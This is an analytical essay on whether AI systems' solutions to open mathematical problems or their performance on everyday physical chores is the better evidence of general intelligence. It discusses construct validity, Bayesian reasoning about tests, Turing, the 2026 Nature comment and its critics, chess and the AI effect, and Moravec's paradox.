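# Is solving open problems in mathematics a fair measure of general intelligence in AI? Research mathematics and everyday physical tasks compared

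## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do many kinds of task, including new ones, about as well as a human. Researchers have never agreed on how to recognise one. The question became more pressing in 2026 because AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics while household robots still failed many ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes. Anyone judging by human standards would have expected AI to manage the chores first, since nearly everyone can clear a table but very few people can do research mathematics. Which of these two facts is better evidence about general intelligence depends on both the AI systems and what a test can prove.

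### The exchange between Wilson and LeCun

On 4 July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, wrote on X that current AI systems beat most people on most problems that a person can solve on paper. Yann LeCun (2026) replied that no car drives itself in all conditions, and that none learns to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager does. He added that no domestic robot does what a ten-year-old can do the first time someone asks, and that no robot is "nearly as smart as a house cat". He concluded that the "G in AGI is nonsense". Wilson agreed that physical agents are not yet generally competent.

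LeCun is a Turing Award winner who ran Meta's AI laboratory for 12 years and left to found AMI, a company that builds models of the physical world. He therefore has a commercial stake in the answer as well as a scientific one. Within the week he told an audience in Paris that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun and Wilson hardly disagreed about the facts. LeCun's post did not dispute the claim about paper problems, and Wilson accepted the point about robots. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier dispute. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did, but disputed whether that counted as general intelligence.

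LeCun's examples also illustrate different abilities. The teenager illustrates fast learning, and the ten-year-old illustrates coping with a request that nobody has rehearsed. The cat cannot solve anything on paper and would fail every definition of AGI that requires human-level performance, so LeCun presumably means that it moves through the world with a flexibility no robot has. These abilities involve more than motors and grippers, but a robot could fail to show any of them because of its motors and grippers. Much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

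### What the terms cover

An open research problem is a mathematical question whose answer no one knew when the system began work on it. The setters of an olympiad question already have the solution, and a system may have seen something close to it in training. An everyday physical task is something most adults do without special training, such as folding laundry or making coffee in a strange kitchen. Such tasks require embodied competence, the ability to perceive, move and handle objects well enough to complete the task. Making the coffee, for example, also requires guessing which cupboard holds the cups and noticing that the machine is out of water.

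General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different kinds of task, including new ones. This definition leaves open which tasks count and whether a system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by these two questions. The split between doing and learning goes back to the origin of the term. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that could serve in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book that put more weight on learning to solve problems unknown when the system was made. Wilson's post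 was about what a system can already do, while LeCun's example of the teenager is about learning.

The choice of tasks can determine the answer before any system is tested. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including the ability to produce outputs, which covers motor movements as well as speech and text. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also list ten abilities, including mathematics, but leave out motor skills and touch because they want to test the mind rather than the equipment through which it senses and acts. A system that reasons superbly but has no hands would therefore lose marks only under the Google DeepMind framework.

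General intelligence and AGI also differ, though writers conflate them; *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a much-discussed comment in *Nature* for doing so. General intelligence may come in degrees, and an animal or a modest machine might have some of it. AGI requires reaching about the human level. A robot that fails at a ten-year-old's chores could fall short of that level and still have a good deal of general intelligence.

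There is no authoritative definition of intelligence. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) borrows four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for judging a proposed definition: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. His example of a definition that fails is the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which would be an exact and simple measure but is not what anyone means by intelligence. Anyone who wants household chores to count as evidence of intelligence has to explain how making coffee differs from sprinting. The difference is presumably that making coffee can involve solving problems, such as finding things in the cupboards or dealing with an empty water tank.

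### Construct validity

No one can observe general intelligence directly, so a proof or a clean kitchen matters here only as evidence of it. Psychologists met this difficulty long ago when they tried to measure anxiety and intelligence. The issue is what they call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that this issue arises whenever researchers accept no single outcome as an adequate definition of the quality.

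They use the thermometer to show how people come to trust a measure. People first judged heat by touch. Mercury readings roughly matched what they felt, different observers read the column alike, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Later the kinetic theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then people had mostly stopped treating touch as the standard. A test of general intelligence would have to start from an equally rough judgement, such as that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators do not, and then gather supporting evidence.

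AI researchers are inconsistent in defining the abilities they test and in showing that their tests measure them. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score language models. Most of the articles defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

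*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that users care little about a system's score on any particular mathematical benchmark and a great deal about whether it can do mathematics. Solving an open research problem is doing mathematics, so it is nearly direct evidence of that ability. Inferring general intelligence from mathematical ability is a larger step, and benchmark scores have not justified it so far. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that the ranking of models on a test of one ability, such as reasoning, matches their rankings on tests of other abilities about as closely as it matches their rankings on other tests of the same ability. The correlations alone cannot show whether the tests fail to separate these abilities or the abilities improve together in current models.

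### Sign, sufficient test and necessary test

People who cite mathematical proofs or everyday chores as evidence about general intelligence often confuse three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an achievement is a sign of general intelligence, meaning that a generally intelligent system is more likely to manage it than a system that is not. The stronger claims are that the achievement is a sufficient test, so that passing proves general intelligence, or a necessary test, so that failing disproves it.

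The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, has been read in all of these ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing thought success was sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play the game badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti for the view that passing is necessary but not sufficient. The entry itself interprets Turing as treating success as probabilistic support for thinking, with confidence rising as a machine does well in more and longer games against more expert judges.

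The standard argument that intelligent behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence is Ned Block's imaginary creature Blockhead, which looks human and runs on a table holding a stored response to every possible input. Its behaviour is faultless, yet Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. One reply is that nobody could build it. The philosophical encyclopedia reports an estimate that a table covering only 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. This doesn't refute the logical point, but it makes Blockhead a poor reason to doubt any actual machine. Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, saw merit in both sides. Passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence, he argued, but refusing to credit a machine that really passed it would look like mere orneriness.

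Distinguishing these claims matters because an objection to one may not affect the others. The pocket calculator shows that superhuman performance in one kind of mathematics is not sufficient for general intelligence, but a proof of a famous conjecture could still be evidence of it. Severe paralysis stops a person from folding laundry without making that person less intelligent, which counts against treating the chore as a necessary test. Folding laundry in one unfamiliar house after another could still be strong evidence of general intelligence in a robot. Research mathematics cannot be necessary for general intelligence at the human level, because almost every human would fail at it.

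### How much a sign is worth

The strength of a sign depends on two probabilities: how likely the observation is from a generally intelligent system, and how likely it is from a narrow one. A worked example helps, with figures invented purely for illustration. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether a system is general or narrow. Suppose too that a general system would have a 0.6 chance of producing a famous proof and a narrow one a 0.3 chance. If the proof arrives, the probability that the system is general becomes

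(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67.

So the proof raises the probability that the system is general from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the system is given a chore that a general system would complete with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.05. The last two rows of the table change only the general system's chance of success, which clumsy hands reduce from 0.9 to 0.3.

| Observation (illustrative figures) | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | Probability of "general", starting from 50% |
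|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the famous proof | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Does not find it | 0.4 | 0.7 | 36% |
| Completes the chore | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Fails the chore | 0.1 | 0.95 | about 10% |
| Completes the chore with poor hands | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Fails the chore with poor hands | 0.7 | 0.95 | about 42% |

If a robot has good hands, failing the chore is very strong evidence that its system is not general. If its hands are poor, failure lowers a 50% estimate that the system is general only to about 42%, because a general system would probably have failed too. Success is strong evidence of generality with either kind of hands, because a narrow system would rarely manage the chore.

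By 2026 there were results of both kinds, a proof and a failed chore. If the two results are independent given whether the system is general or narrow, the invented figures imply a probability of about 17% that the system is general if its hands are good and about 60% if they are poor, even though the mathematical result is the same in both cases.

Sufficient and necessary tests are the extreme cases of the same arithmetic. A test is sufficient if a narrow system has no chance of passing it, and necessary if a general system has no chance of failing it. Real tests fall between these extremes, and people disagree about where. Someone who thinks theorem-proving suits computers for reasons unrelated to general intelligence will raise the narrow system's 0.3, which makes a proof weaker evidence of general intelligence. The reasons robots fail at physical tasks affect the 0.9.

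A narrow system that can settle one famous problem will probably settle others, so each further proof adds less evidence of general intelligence than the first. A system that proved a theorem, ran a negotiation well and tidied a kitchen would provide stronger evidence than one that produced ten proofs, because no single narrow talent would explain all three.

### The four positions

Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests of the same quality don't agree as expected, we can't tell from the result whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the quality itself. Proofs and chores, as tests of general intelligence in AI, now give conflicting results, and the rival positions differ over which of the three is at fault.

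Some hold that intellectual achievement, including research mathematics, is strong evidence of general intelligence and that having a body is irrelevant. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), defends a view of this kind. Others, with LeCun's ten-year-old in mind, think everyday physical competence is the better test, because it requires learning quickly and coping with surroundings no one has prepared. A third group accepts both as evidence but considers neither sufficient, and wants a profile of many abilities, such as the one Burnell and colleagues propose. The most radical position is that there is no single general intelligence to measure. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans themselves are specialists, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats any claim of general intelligence as undefined until someone states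 the range of tasks.

LeCun is one of Goldfeder's co-authors, and his post of 4 July drew on two of these positions, which are in tension. If "general" does not describe a real property, a robot's clumsiness cannot show that a machine lacks it, although it can still be used against people who call today's systems general.

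## The case that research mathematics shows general intelligence without a body

The view that intellectual achievement is strong evidence of general intelligence, and that a body is irrelevant, goes back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the game now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator sends typed questions to hidden players. Turing liked the game partly because it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He wrote that nobody should penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask them to demonstrate it.

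Typed questions can still cover many subjects. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, spends half a minute on an addition problem and gets it wrong, and then finds a checkmate. But the line between body and intellect is not perfectly sharp. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a sighted interrogator could ask how things look.

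Later in the paper, Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. It would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. He thought this mattered little, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that a pupil can learn as long as pupil and teacher can communicate somehow. Many people favoured starting with a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and wanted to try both. His test separated intellect from body, but he left open whether anyone could build an intelligent machine without giving it senses.

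### The argument of the *Nature* comment

Chen and colleagues, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, applied Turing's approach to the language models of early 2026. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning. They start from an informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and refine it in terms of breadth (ability across many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They set no exact threshold, but use clear cases such as humans and pocket calculators to show roughly where it lies.

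They then drop requirements that no individual human meets, or that humans meet only because of their biology. A generally intelligent system can make mistakes, know nothing about whole fields and work differently from a brain, and it does not have to surpass humans. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports their example of the octopus, which can control each of its eight arms independently. No human can do that, but nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

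People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues want machines to be judged the same way. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. If one system converses, writes competent stories, solves physics problems and proves theorems, general intelligence would explain the whole range, while the rival hypothesis requires a separate trick for each ability.

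Johnson describes how Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, another group at the same university had found that judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that frontier models had already reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They did not think the superhuman tier was necessary, because hardly any humans reach it. The proofs that AI systems found later in 2026 are the obvious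 candidates for that tier.

Those proofs also strengthen the weakest part of the argument, its reply to critics who call language models "stochastic parrots." These critics hold that the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. Solving an open research problem is better evidence against this view than solving an olympiad question, because there was no known solution to copy.

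The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, revived the objection behind Block's imaginary Blockhead, a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its responses in a table. The objection is weaker for open problems, because whoever filled in the table would already have needed the proof. A table of all possible strings of symbols would contain the proof, but something would still have to find it among the nonsense.

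Research mathematics has two further advantages as evidence. In formal verification, a computer program such as Lean checks a proof line by line, so a system cannot pass by sounding persuasive, as it easily could with a human interrogator. The whole task also consists of symbols, from stating the problem to checking the proof, so a system without a body is at no disadvantage.

Proving theorems is not enough to show general intelligence. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a system that did nothing else would have depth without breadth, like a very good calculator. Their case depends on systems that can also do many other things, and mathematics is the most demanding part of that case.

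### The argument from paralysis

Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias that people apply only to AI. They argue that people would consider an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, or a brain kept alive in a vat, and would regard something that answered every question accurately but never moved as "profoundly intelligent". Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that motor capabilities are "separable from general intelligence".

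The imaginary cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that the alien and the brain seem *intelligent*, whereas the claim is about *general* intelligence. Daniel Story noticed a tension with the definition. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, the standard is already a human one, and some of those tasks may involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for the omission. Both replies are reasonable, but they settle by definition what the alien example was meant to show.

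Stephen Hawking is a better example because he was a real person. The argument from paralysis rests only on the fact that people like him can hardly move and yet are as intelligent as anyone. It rules out any test of general intelligence that would fail a system just because it can't fold a shirt.

The lives of Stephen Hawking and Helen Keller don't show that an intelligence could form without a body. Hawking fell ill as a young man, after a childhood of walking, climbing and handling things, and he could see and hear all his life. Keller lost her sight and hearing as an infant but could move and touch, and she learned her first words when her teacher spelled them into her palm. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) combines their cases in a "Helen-Hawking model" of AGI, with human-level cognition but without human-level senses or dexterity. Neither of them had both sets of limitations. Even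 in that model, the system needs some way to interact with the world, such as a screen, a keyboard and a mouse.

People born without the use of their limbs are a stronger example than either, and many grow up with ordinary intelligence. This is evidence against the idea that a child must handle objects to develop a mind. But they too see, hear and feel, and other people carry them and bring them things. No human case shows general intelligence without any bodily experience.

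This gap matters to someone who wants to know how to build a generally intelligent machine, but it matters less to someone testing a finished one. If a system without a body passed every intellectual test, nobody could dismiss the result by claiming that intelligence can form only through a body, because that claim would itself be in dispute. Language models also learn from text written by people who have bodies, so they may acquire second-hand some of what a child learns by touch. Whether that is enough is a factual question, and Hawking's example doesn't help answer it.

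The argument from paralysis also covers fewer failures than its users tend to assume. A paralysed person who cannot make coffee can usually tell a helper how to make it. Burnell and colleagues likewise separate the ability to execute an action from the ability to decide which action to attempt. Paralysis affects only execution. If an AI system could not guide a helper through the same task in an unfamiliar kitchen, its lack of a body would not excuse the failure. The argument therefore applies when a robot fails because of its grippers, but not when its controlling system chose the wrong action.

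### Why Levels of AGI does not require physical ability

In *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion more carefully. They rated AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled human, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman", better than everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. They defined a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

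They left out physical tasks partly because most of the nine definitions of AGI they reviewed already did so, and because AI's physical abilities lagged behind its other abilities. They accepted that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world behind some cognitive tasks. Even then, they reasoned, a body would be essential to some ways of building AGI without being part of the standard for it. They thought a system that could also cook would be more general than one that could not, but they treated physical ability as an addition and regarded learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites.

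It is sound to separate the standard for AGI from the way to build it, and doing so deals with the gap in the argument from paralysis. The reasons for excluding physical tasks from the standard are weaker. A task is not irrelevant to general intelligence because machines are bad at it, and a definition is not correct because most people use it. Cooking, cleaning and repairing things also take up a large part of human life, so a standard that leaves them out covers much less than what humans can do. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better reason, which is that they want to test the mind apart from its equipment, but this assumes that the two can be told apart.

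*Levels of AGI* supports the claim that general intelligence doesn't require a body, but not the claim that research mathematics is enough to show it. Morris and colleagues require at least competent performance on *most* cognitive tasks, so they would class a superhuman theorem-prover that could do nothing else as a narrow system. They rated the language models of September 2023 as still only "emerging" in mathematics, among other subjects. Mathematics has since become one of the models' most impressive strengths, but under this framework that counts as progress in one area among many.

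DeepMind's later framework, which puts motor control in the same faculty as writing and speech, is less clear about whether general intelligence requires a body. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind humans in any faculty would fail to match the generality of human intelligence. But they do not specify how to combine the scores within a faculty, so the framework does not determine whether a system that wrote superbly but could not move would fall short.

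### Objections about behaviour and mechanism

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus object that Chen and colleagues mistake good test results for general intelligence. They say the term AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Tests isolate narrow skills, and developers can train systems to pass them. Years earlier, the chatbot Eugene Goostman had reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting the gullibility of non-expert judges.

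They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody took this to mean that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

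Both points weaken the evidence from the Turing-test tier. They weaken the evidence from open research problems less, because no developer can train a system on an answer that nobody has, and a proof checker does not accept an argument just because it sounds convincing. The experiment with news sources also supports the claim about mechanism less than it seems to, because the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour, namely how confident the answers were. The qualities that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors require of AGI (reliability, coping with novelty, pursuing goals) are also things a system does. So they share more of Chen and colleagues' method than they admit, and their real complaint is that the tests of behaviour so far are too narrow and too lenient. That complaint is a good one, and answering it would take evidence from very different kinds of task rather than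 more proofs.

By early 2026 language models had solved several of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors expected such results to be cited as evidence of general intelligence. They replied that the results came from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* quoted similar cautions from researchers who had used AI on Erdős problems. The researchers wrote that the right expert could easily have solved any of the questions they had answered, and that several earlier AI "solutions" had turned out to be in the literature already.

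The point about obscurity was fair at the time, but it can't apply to the famous problems that AI systems solved later in the year, which many strong mathematicians had attempted. The point about recombination may still hold, but it proves less than it seems to, since human mathematicians also build proofs largely from known techniques. Most of mathematics consists of working out consequences, and Turing argued in 1950 that people see no virtue in this work because they wrongly assume that a mind which knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

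The remaining objections are that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on humans to set their tasks. The objection about long reasoning is hard to maintain after the proofs of later 2026. On goals, Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, and they compare language models to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. They also give little weight to how much data the models need to learn, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good answer if general intelligence is a matter of what a system can already do, but it does not answer those who think general intelligence is the ability to learn new things quickly. LeCun, for example, points to a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours.

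### Feser's objection that AI only simulates intelligence

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the whole method. He finds the definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are presumably those that require intelligence. He also finds it too broad. Chen and colleagues call a chess program a narrow intelligence, but Feser says it only mimics intelligence. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and so cannot tell it from pyrite. He regards the abilities they list, such as those in mathematics and science, as effects of intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

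These complaints rest on an argument about how computers work. Feser says that a stage magician's methods could only ever simulate magic, and that we know this without weighing it against other explanations of what we saw. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so whatever they produce is also a simulation, and better programs would only make it more convincing. He therefore denies that inference to the best explanation has any role here.

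A fairly good answer to the complaint about definitions is that measurement can begin with rough judgements about clear cases, as the history of the thermometer shows. Chen and colleagues begin this way. Feser's miner had a real problem, but chemists solved it by running more tests on the metal.

The comparison with magic is harder to assess because it doesn't separate the product from the understanding behind it. A magician who pretends to saw an assistant in half leaves the assistant in one piece, but a computer that "pretends" to prove a theorem has proved it if the proof passes the checker. Feser can reply that the computer proved the theorem without understanding it. But that objection is about understanding, and general intelligence here means an ability to do things. When readers of his blog asked whether his view implied that there was any task a computer could never perform, one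 of his defenders answered that Feser's point does not depend on how good the simulation becomes.

If that is right, Feser's objection doesn't support physical tests either. By the same reasoning, a robot that could clean any kitchen would only be simulating a competent cleaner. A mathematical proof is also closer than cleaning to what Feser calls intelligence, since it consists of abstract concepts, propositions and logical steps.

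Maudlin's view is more moderate. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says that the inference must use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance until he learns that someone has been stocking the shelves with imitations. Similarly, knowing that engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text should make us slower to see intelligence in what the models write. This is correct as a point about probability. It also weakens the argument from paralysis, because people had reasons besides Hawking's typed sentences to think him intelligent. It has less force against a proof, because although the style of mathematics is easy to imitate, an imitation would almost never pass the checker.

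### Chess and the AI effect

The history of chess shows that an intellectual feat does not necessarily prove general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse to play because it was bored with chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching a huge number of positions. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table from *Levels of AGI*, which lists Deep Blue as a narrow system at the level of the top one percent of skilled adults.

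Hofstadter and the others had reasoned from the example of humans, since people who play chess well can also hold a conversation and plan a holiday. They underestimated how well a narrow system could play. Suppose a general system has a 0.6 chance of beating the champion and a narrow one has a 0.01 chance. If a system is initially as likely to be general as narrow, a victory makes it 98% likely to be general. If the narrow system's chance is also 0.6, the victory provides no evidence either way. To judge which figure was right, people needed to know how machines play chess, because the victory would look the same in either case.

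Mathematics, like chess, might not require general intelligence. Once someone has stated a problem formally, a proof is a sequence of legal moves, as a game of chess is, and a computer can check each one. This similarity is a reason to doubt that proofs are evidence of general intelligence. But a chess position offers a few dozen moves, while a mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate result at any point, and most of the difficulty lies in finding a useful one. Deep Blue was also built only to play chess, whereas Chen and colleagues make their case about language models that also write, converse and program. This weakens the objection from chess but does not remove it, because a system with many abilities could still owe its mathematics to one highly trained skill that contributes little to the rest.

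Defenders of AI complain that once a machine can do something, people tend to decide that it never required intelligence. This habit is known as the AI effect, and people have responded this way to chess, speech recognition and reading printed text. The best-known summary of it, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, comes from a book by Hofstadter, who credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Turing had already compared this reasoning to peeling an onion. We explain one function of the mind mechanically, decide that it was only a skin over the real mind, and look underneath. He asked whether we would ever reach the real mind, or only a last skin with nothing inside.

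After a machine succeeds at a task, people can have good reason to conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they had thought. Deep Blue gave them such a reason for chess, because it searched 200 million positions a second and couldn't do anything else. The revision is suspect when it comes before anyone has looked at how the machine did the task, or when the reason offered would also disqualify humans, as "it only recombines known techniques" would.

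Definitions of AGI have also shifted in AI's favour. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If it is unfair to stop counting chess as intelligent activity because machines mastered it, it is equally unfair to stop counting housework because they have not.

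The term "AI-complete" rests on the same idea as the chess predictions. Fanya Montalvo coined it for problems that a machine could solve only if it had general intelligence. She modelled it on "NP-complete", which in the theory of computation describes the hardest problems in a certain large class, any one of which would yield solutions to all the others. People once called machine translation AI-complete, and language models now translate well. Either translation was never AI-complete, as Marcus would say, or today's models have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues would say, and the label does not settle which is true.

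Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a stricter definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if humans can solve it and a computer could efficiently convert every other AI problem into it. Research mathematics probably fails that test. To convert "tidy this kitchen" into a theorem, a system would have to describe the kitchen in symbols, decide what counts as tidy and predict what will happen when it lifts a stack of wet plates, which is most of the thinking the chore requires. Law has a milder form of the same limitation. In the discussion at Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter said that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions and some of a judge's reasons are never written down. A published proof, by contrast, contains nearly everything that justifies its conclusion. Mathematics is therefore an unusually fair test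 for a system trained only on text, but it is not representative of the problems that people solve.

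## The case that everyday physical competence is the better test

People who prefer physical tests think most human intelligence lies in abilities we hardly notice, such as seeing, moving about and handling things. In their view, a mathematician does something harder when crossing a cluttered room and picking up the chalk than when proving a theorem.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now known as Moravec's paradox, and Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* to argue against it.

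*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the experience behind this view. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had two chess computers that ranked among the hundred best players in the world, while roboticists could build only an unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

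Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Every human and most animals have these skills, so nobody admires them. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain still does it badly, but until computers arrived we had nothing to compare ourselves with. Moravec concluded that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and just seems difficult to us.

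Moravec judged the computers of his day to be a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. In arithmetic, William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong, while a computer produced more than a billion digits in 1989. Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina, and extrapolated that it would need ten trillion to match the whole brain.

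The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar evolutionary argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates to 550 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000. From this timeline, he inferred that language and reason must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings.

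The dates are weak evidence for that conclusion. Abstract thought may have evolved late because it was of little use earlier. An old skill also doesn't necessarily require intelligence. Photosynthesis doesn't, though by Brooks's own chronology life took a billion years to arrive at it. The age of a skill may suggest that engineers will struggle to copy it, but using it as a test of intelligence requires a further argument.

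Moravec's account also contains a tension. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older knowledge, gained by sensing and moving, supports it. A machine without that knowledge should then reason poorly, and Moravec thought the machines of his time did. He remarked that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. If abstract reasoning is easy for machines, the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence of general intelligence. If it depends on a great deal of underlying knowledge, they are strong evidence that the systems have that knowledge or something that serves the same function. People who cite Moravec against the proofs need reasoning to be easy for machines, so they cannot also rely on his claim that it depends on this older knowledge.

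### Minsky and Brooks on skills we do not notice

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had a better reason for thinking everyday tasks require intelligence. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a robot that he and Seymour Papert began building in the late 1960s to stack children's blocks. It needed hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, some used touch to check what the camera seemed to show, and others checked that each planned step had happened. Even the common-sense rule against taking a block from the tower to build it higher was hard to program. Minsky and Papert found many everyday problems more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard.

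Much of this difficulty came from planning, noticing when a plan had failed and keeping one goal from spoiling another, not from the robot's hand. Most people would count these abilities as intelligent. Minsky thought we overlook them because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People become conscious of a mental process mainly when it goes wrong, so, as Minsky wrote elsewhere in the book, we cannot trust our offhand judgements about which of our abilities are simple.

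Minsky had gone further in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). He argued that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. In his view, geniuses have the same abilities in better balance, along with more drive and perhaps better ways of learning. If he was right, a test of common sense measures most of what a genius has. But he was describing people, who acquire common sense long before they attempt research. A machine might learn to do research before it acquires common sense, or acquire only one of the two.

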